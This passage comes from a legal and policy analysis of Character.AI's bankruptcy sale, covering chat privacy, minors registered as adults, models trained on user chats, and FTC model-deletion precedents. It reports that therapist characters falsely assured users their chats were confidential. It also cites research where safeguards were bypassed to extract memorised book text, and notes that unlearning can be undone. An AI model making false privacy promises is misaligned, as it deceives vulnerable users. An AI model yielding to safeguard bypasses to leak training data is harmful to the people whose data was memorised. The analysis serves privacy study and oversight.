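| A risk score linked to that address | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| The pharmacist's message, with all her account details removed | Probably not |
| What she wrote about her brother | Not as his information, because he did not give it to the company |

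These answers depend mostly on the last part of the definition. Beyond the listed contact details, it covers other information only if disclosing it "will result in" someone identifying or contacting the customer. Because "will" is a strict standard, a message that might identify its writer after some searching may not meet it.

The states could argue for a broader reading. Because Character.AI links each chat to a profile, a court could consider the record as the buyer will receive it instead of testing each sentence separately. That approach seems more sensible for this sale, but the choice may not matter much, because the email addresses alone make it a sale of personally identifiable information.

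The narrow reading would matter if a bankrupt company deleted the names and email addresses and sold only the text. The company could then argue that section 363(b)(1) did not apply, even if it had promised never to sell users' information. Under that reading, the pharmacist would have no ombudsman, although her neighbours could recognise her immediately from the text.

The US Trustee seems to have recognized the problem. Its October objection distinguishes "PII (as defined by the Code)" from "other sensitive personal information", according to Bot Mutiny. Thomson, the ombudsman, can advise Shannon on both kinds of information but cannot expand the statutory definition of PII.

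### What the characters promised

RadioShack posted its privacy promise on signs in its shops, while Character.AI's characters made theirs during private conversations, sometimes because the user had asked.

In an exchange quoted in the US Trustee's filing, a user asked a character whether it would share what they told it. The character replied, "Not without your explicit permission," and called itself "a safe, confidential space". With the Consumer Federation's letter, Winters enclosed a January 2026 report in which a researcher tested five of the service's most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters. All five told the researcher that the conversation was confidential, Rijo reports. The sample is small, but these were the characters that people seeking help were most likely to choose. Winters also enclosed a complaint about "therapist" chatbots that 22 organisations had signed in June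 2025, so the company had more than a year before its bankruptcy to deal with the problem.

It is unclear whether such a promise can bind the company. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible after the chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. That decision has no authority in Delaware, but its reasoning is easy to apply. A company that lets software answer its customers' questions should be responsible for the answers.

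Character.AI's position is better than Air Canada's in two ways. The airline's chatbot was meant to give customers facts, whereas Character.AI offers fiction and warns users to treat it as fiction. Users also design many of the characters, so another user may have written the description of the "therapist" that promised to keep a secret.

Neither point fully answers the complaint. Although the stranger wrote the description, Character.AI's own model wrote the reply. A user can also know that a therapist is imaginary and still reasonably believe what it says about privacy, because that is a statement about the app, not the story.

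A court would probably be reluctant to hold that every such reply created a contract. The replies are more useful as evidence that the company misled consumers. Character.AI has a record of each promise and the user who received it, whereas nobody knows which RadioShack customers read the store's signs. Character.AI could search the characters' replies for assurances of confidentiality and leave those conversations out of the sale, or ask those users for consent. The search would miss some assurances, and software would have to scan private chats, though only the characters' messages.

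### Children who appear in the records as adults

The exclusion of under-18 accounts misses any child Character.AI has recorded as an adult, and no public figure shows how many children gave a false age. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has surveyed children aged 8 to 17 who have social media profiles. It reported in 2022 that about a third had an adult's age on their profile, and in 2024 that 22% did. If Character.AI's young American users gave false ages at similar rates, the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors would be only 68% to 78% of the true number, and another 600,000 to 1 million children's accounts would be recorded as adults'.

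That estimate is rough because British children on social media may behave differently, and one child can open several accounts. Teenagers also had more reason to claim to be adults after the end of 2024, when Character.AI gave minors a more restricted model.

Language models could find many accounts of children who registered as adults, using the same methods that could identify anonymous users. A user who mentions a maths test, a curfew and a learner's permit is probably a minor, even if she entered an adult's birth date. Character.AI already monitors conversations for safety, so scanning adults' chats once more before a sale would intrude less than selling a child's chats by mistake.

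The software would sometimes classify an adult as a child because she was playing a schoolgirl in a story. If the company then excluded her account from the sale, she would lose her chat history but could get it back by proving her age. A child whose chats the company wrongly sold would have no comparable remedy once the new owner had read them. The company should therefore exclude any account when it is unsure of the user's age.

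Adults who joined as children pose a separate problem. Character.AI could exclude from the sale everything they wrote before turning 18, but later messages in long conversations can repeat what was said in earlier ones. A 19-year-old may remind her character of what her stepfather did when she was 14, and the character may bring it up again unprompted. A cut-off date would remove the original message but leave the later ones that repeat it.

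Some child users have died. Sewell Setzer III was 14, and his death led to the 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI, which his mother settled in October 2026. Jones points out that nobody has said whether Setzer's chats are still in the company's data. Letting users delete their histories before the sale would not help in a case like his unless the company let parents do the same.

### XY Magazine and the limits of the comparison

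Intimate information about young people has come up in a bankruptcy before. *XY* was an American magazine for gay teenagers and young men that stopped publishing in 2007, and its website let readers post personal profiles and photos. It had promised readers never to share their information with anybody. When its founder, Peter Ian Cummings, went bankrupt in 2010, two of his former business partners tried to obtain the customer data. According to press accounts at the time, the data covered about 100,000 subscribers and as many as a million online profiles.

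David Vladeck, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, warned the parties in July 2010 that selling or even using the data could break the law. Many readers had been minors living with their parents when they signed up, and might not have told their families that they were gay. Vladeck recommended destroying the data, and the parties eventually did.

The case resembled the Character.AI dispute in several ways. The profiles revealed something that could do serious harm if misused, and the company had promised confidentiality. A boy who subscribed at 15 in 2000 was 25 by the time of the bankruptcy, so a rule that protected only current minors would not have covered him. A bankruptcy court has therefore faced data this sensitive before.

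But *XY*'s readers had written their profiles for other readers to see, while few Character.AI users expected anyone to read their chats. The profiles were also short, and the most dangerous fact in them was the same for nearly everyone, whereas each chat history contains different secrets. Because *XY* had already closed, its readers lost nothing if the data was destroyed, but Character.AI's users could lose a service they still use.

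Genomes are more sensitive than chats in some respects, because they are permanent and shared with relatives. Chats go out of date as people change. Someone who wrote about suicide at 16 may be well at 30, and the old conversation may matter less each year.

A stranger with a copy of someone's genome needs specialist knowledge to learn much from it, and would mostly learn probabilities. Anyone who can read can understand a chat, which may reveal things DNA does not, such as an affair, a crime or a plan to leave a violent husband. This makes chats particularly useful for blackmail. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from individual patients and published some of their therapists' notes.

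Character.AI's data seems new because it combines these features. The records are as candid as therapy notes, cover far more people than Vastaamo's did, and mix fact with fiction so that nobody can separate the two by column. The company may also have built parts of the records into its AI models.

### Why some users would want the sale

Destroying the chats would protect users' privacy but distress some of them. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed its users for *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024) and found that some grieved for their companions as they would for a person.

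The company could let people download their conversations before destroying them. That would suit someone who wanted a keepsake, but to continue the relationship, a user needs the character, a model that can play it and the chat history for the model to draw on, and all three have to go to the same place.

When one American medical practice buys another, federal health privacy law generally lets the patients' records go with it without each patient's consent, since the patients still need care. The law can allow this because the buyer must be, or become, a health care provider or similar body with the same duty of confidentiality. Character.AI is not a health care provider, even when one of its characters claims to be a psychiatrist, so a buyer of its chats takes on no such duty. Users who want to keep their characters have a good reason to support a transfer, but they need the sale order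 to require the confidentiality that patients get by law.

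## AI models trained on the chats

Character.AI has promised not to include the accounts of under-18 users "or their associated data" in the sale, but the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, will still get the company's AI models. If Character.AI trained those models on children's conversations, the buyer would receive something made from the chats, and possibly some of their wording.

### From a chat to a model

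Suppose a 15-year-old wrote to a "therapist" character in March 2023: "I told Coach Ellery my knee hurts. Really I've stopped eating before practice." Character.AI would have stored the message in a database with her account, the time and the character's name. The company could find the message and delete it, or leave it out of the copy of the database it makes for a buyer.

To train a model, a company copies conversations from its database into a training set. It usually filters them first, for example by dropping very short chats and removing email addresses. "Coach Ellery" would probably get through the filter, because software can't easily tell a real coach from a fictional one. Deleting the girl's account does not remove her chats from the training set unless the company finds and deletes that copy too. If the company removed her account number to protect her privacy, it may no longer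 be able to tell which text was hers.

In training, the model predicts each word of a conversation from the words before it, and software then adjusts the model's weights to make the real next word slightly more likely. Training on the girl's message would make "Ellery" a little more likely after "I told Coach" through tiny changes to a vast number of weights, which millions of other chats also change. No single weight contains her message, so nobody can delete it like a row in a database. The model mostly retains general patterns, such as how worried teenagers write and which replies kept them talking, but it occasionally retains exact words too.

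If the company starts a new model from the old weights, or trains a smaller model to imitate the old one, the new model can inherit these effects even if the company has since deleted every copy of the girl's chat.

The promise about under-18 accounts clearly covers the database. It may also cover copies in the training datasets, which Jones lists among the assets for sale. But few people would read "associated data" in the company's 2 December announcement to include a model's weights.

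### What Character.AI has disclosed about its training

Character.AI states in its published training-data documentation, as Jones describes it, that it uses people's interactions with the service to train its models, and that the data it processes and filters may contain personal information. Since 1 January 2026 a California law has required generative AI companies to post a summary of their training datasets, according to The American Bazaar, and Character.AI presumably published the document for that reason. The girl's parents can't learn from such a summary whether the company used her conversation.

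Kentucky's complaint alleges that the company and its founders "failed to disclose" that they used children's data to improve the model, according to The Record. The recent documentation doesn't refute that charge, because people who signed up in 2023 couldn't have read it then.

The company's models may also have different origins. It has told users that its service runs on its "own deep learning models", which it "built and trained from the ground up", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. But in October 2024 its interim chief executive told the *Financial Times* that the company had stopped building large models from scratch because of the cost. It has since adapted models that other companies release openly. Chats could therefore have shaped one model from early in its training and another only in a final round.

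Character.AI appears to have records that could settle much of this. Jones reports that, according to the states' filings, the company told its proposed buyer it had kept records identifying, "in material respects", where the transferred training data for each model came from and which consents and policies applied. That admission helps the states, because a company with such records can't easily argue that nobody could work out which models used children's chats.

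However, the statement's phrase "in material respects" allows gaps, and records of where a dataset came from may not identify the people in it. The statement would also expire at closing, like the contract's other representations about users, which Rijo describes. The records should therefore be inspected before the sale, and Thomson, the ombudsman, is the obvious person to do it. North Carolina's attorney general has said that Thomson will report to the court before it releases any assets, according to Bot Mutiny.

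### How much training text a model can repeat

Researchers have recovered long passages of training text from language models, though mostly from famous books. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang (2026) gave commercial chatbots the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4% before it refused to continue.

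Unlike the girl's message, Harry Potter appears on the internet many times, in whole or in part, and repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, had memorised 42% of the same novel well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time, but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. A private conversation that enters a training set once should be closer to *Sandman Slim*, or even harder to recover.

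A model's size also limits how much of the chats it can memorise. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter (roughly, one weight). At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 31 gigabytes of memorised detail from all its training data, including web pages and books. It could keep some of the conversations from 21 million accounts word for word, but not all of them.

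Chats may be more exposed than these figures suggest, because of how companies prepare them for training. If Character.AI made a separate training example for each reply and included the earlier conversation each time, the girl's first message would appear again in every later example from that chat. In a conversation of 300 replies, the model might be trained on that message 300 times. Public descriptions of the company's training don't reveal whether it did this or removed the repeats.

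*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar et al., 2025) describes an experiment closer to this case. The researchers further trained models on text containing people's email addresses, then checked which addresses they could get the models to produce. Adding more people's addresses made the models up to about 7.5 times as likely to reveal the addresses of others. Removing some people's data and retraining could also expose addresses that the models had not revealed before. If Character.AI retrained a model without children's chats, it would therefore need to test the new model for leaks of adults' information too.

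Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Character.AI's own models reveal users' chats, and even a careful test might miss a great deal. Hayes and colleagues (2025) used some of the strongest known methods for guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. In realistic conditions, the methods scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The girl's parents therefore could not expect to prove that the company had used her chat by questioning the model, which is another reason the company's records matter.

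Smirks and Pangs would receive adults' conversations in full, so it wouldn't need to extract them from a model. Extraction matters more for the children's chats that the company has promised to withhold, or if someone later bought or stole the models alone. The chance that a model would repeat a child's words is probably small for most children, but the company hasn't published a figure.

### Whether a model can be made to forget

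Character.AI could try to remove the children's chats from its models through "unlearning", adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain text. A common method trains the model to assign that text a lower probability, while further training on other text preserves its general abilities.

The effects of unlearning often don't last. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. The models still retained an average of 21% of what they were supposed to forget. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that they often rounded to the same values as the original weights.

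Further training can undo unlearning too. Che and colleagues (2025) found that they could reverse leading unlearning methods with only 16 steps of additional training. They tested dangerous biological knowledge, which a model may have learned from many documents, so one girl's message might be easier to suppress. But a buyer that owns the weights can compress or retrain them at any time, and might bring back the text without meaning to.

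Before it could make a model unlearn children's chats, the company would also have to find them in the training set, including those of children who had registered as adults.

Training a new model without the disputed chats is more reliable than making an existing model unlearn them, but it may be possible to get close to the same result with less computing power. In small experiments, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate a version that had undergone unlearning. The copy resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, and needed 60% to 80% as much computing power. Nobody seems to have shown that this works on a commercial companion chatbot.

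### The states' request and the FTC orders behind it

According to Jones, the states asked Shannon in their November objection to exclude both sensitive data and models trained on it, but the Illinois Attorney General's summary of the objection does not mention models. The states may consider the models a secondary demand, or may have found them harder to explain in a press release.

The Consumer Federation of America had raised the issue a week earlier. Ben Winters told Shannon that users' chats are built into the company's models, and that "there is precedent for demanding algorithmic disgorgement", a legal term for deleting a model. Rijo notes that the letter did not ask for any particular order.

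The states cite two FTC cases as precedents. The first was against Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, when for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology. It had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. Under the 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photos from closed accounts, the face data of users who had not consented, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

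The second case, in 2022, involved WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the app collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. Children could sign up by claiming to be at least 13, and hundreds later changed their birth dates to show they were younger but kept their accounts. The companies paid $1.5 million. They also had to destroy the children's data and any models or algorithms built with personal information collected through Kurbo from children under 13.

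Kurbo is the better precedent for Character.AI because it involved children who had given a false age and a company that had allegedly failed to get their parents' consent. It supports deleting models trained on the data of children under 13, but it doesn't directly support the states' broader request, which covers teenagers' chats and adults' sensitive conversations. For those, the states would need a case more like Everalbum, in which the FTC accused the company of misleading people about how it used their data.

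Both companies agreed to their orders, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have forced them to destroy the models. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, also had a replacement in its latest face recognition model, which it said did not use Ever users' data.

### Model deletion in bankruptcy

The FTC has ordered bankrupt companies to delete algorithms at least twice, though not as part of a sale. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in 2018, after the scandal over its use of Facebook data. In 2019 the FTC ordered it to destroy the data it had deceptively collected and any algorithms derived from it. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, then in Chapter 11, agreed to delete its face recognition system's photos and the models derived from them. That settlement needed the bankruptcy court's approval.

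Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory laws. The FTC or a state could therefore seek to have a model deleted during Character.AI's bankruptcy. No bankruptcy judge appears to have made model deletion a condition of a section 363 sale.

Shannon could take a less drastic step than the FTC did and keep the models out of the sale, leaving them with Character.AI until someone decided what to do with them. This would be easier to reverse than destroying them, but Character.AI would have to keep the models secure, as it would the children's chats.

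### The European opinion on models and personal data

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, published an opinion on what happens when one company uses a model that another may have trained unlawfully. Ireland's regulator had requested the opinion. The board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people in its training data or extract their information by querying it.

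If the model still contains personal data, a company that takes it over should check whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. Regulators can order changes, impose fines or, in some cases, order deletion of the whole model. But if the model is truly anonymous, the EU's data protection law does not apply to its later use, even if the training was unlawful.

The European opinion depends largely on whether personal data remains in the model, but the FTC made Everalbum delete its models because of how the company had built them, whether or not anyone could recover a face from them. The American argument is stronger for Character.AI, given how little anyone knows about what its models have memorised.

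The opinion doesn't bind Shannon, but if Smirks and Pangs kept serving Europeans, it would have to take the opinion seriously. Jones argues that European authorities should examine any transfer of data or models covered by EU law.

### What excluding the models would cost

The buyer's objection is understandable, because a companion app can't run without a model and this app's models are a large part of what sets it apart from competitors. Neither side has published a separate value for the models, but Smirks and Pangs might well lower its bid or withdraw if it had to leave them all behind. Creditors would then lose money, and familiar characters might sound different to users.

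Retraining also takes computing power, lawful data and people who know how to do it, and most of Character.AI's staff have left. The cost would depend heavily on which model the states wanted to exclude. If the company had adapted an openly available model, the buyer could download the original and repeat only the final training, leaving out the disputed chats. Replacing a model Character.AI built from scratch would cost far more, although the buyer could switch to an open model instead.

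Excluding the models would also be legally difficult because no court has found that the company used children's data unlawfully, although Kentucky has alleged it. The FTC orders came from settlements that resolved the agency's claims, whereas Shannon would be acting while the main accusation was still unproven. The states answer that a sale could make any later remedy much harder to obtain. For example, Smirks and Pangs might argue that the release it wants for past "user interactions" also protects the models trained on them.

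Excluding every model from the sale would be hard to justify on the present evidence. Shannon could have Thomson inspect the records of each model's training data, and hold back any model that the company had trained, without their parents' consent, on data from children it knew were under 13. He could allow the sale of the others on condition that the buyer kept the records and agreed to retrain or delete any model that a court later found the company had built unlawfully. The order would need to state that the sale did not free the buyer from such a ruling. Smirks and Pangs would have to accept these terms, but it would have a working app on the first day.

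### Copies outside the sale

According to TechCrunch, which Bot Mutiny cites, Disney's licence covers some of Character.AI's intellectual property but no user chats. Public descriptions don't make clear whether it includes any trained models. If it does, Disney could receive a model trained on users' conversations without the conversations themselves. Because the licence is non-exclusive, the same model could go to both buyers, and excluding it from one deal would not keep it out of the other.

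Google has had a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model technology since August 2024, when it also hired the company's founders. It is not public whether Google received models trained on chats. If it did, Shannon's orders about Smirks and Pangs would not remove Google's copies, and a state that wanted them deleted would have to pursue Google separately.

### Google's offer for Spirit Airlines' employee data

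A buyer may want personal data solely to train AI models, as another bankruptcy in 2026 shows. Google offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for a large quantity of employees' personal data for this purpose. The deal was still pending when Smalley reported it at the end of October, and several members of Congress had objected. The offer equalled Smirks and Pangs' opening cash bid for Character.AI's app, brand, models and chats together.

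Google's plan would be much harder to defend as the continuation of a business. Smirks and Pangs can say it needs the chats so that users can keep talking to their characters, but Spirit's former employees would get no service from Google in return for their data. California's privacy law covers employees, and its exception for business transfers would be hard to apply to a buyer that is not taking over any part of the airline.

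Yet the Bankruptcy Code gives those employees less protection than it gives Character.AI's users. Its definition of personally identifiable information covers only information people provide as consumers, and a pilot who gave Spirit her address did so to get a job. So section 363(b)(1) would probably not restrict the sale of her data, even if Spirit had promised to keep it private, and the Code would not require an ombudsman.

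The employees have one advantage in timing if Google has not yet received the data, because the court can still refuse the sale or limit what Google may train on it. Nobody would then have to work out how to remove a pilot's emails from a model.
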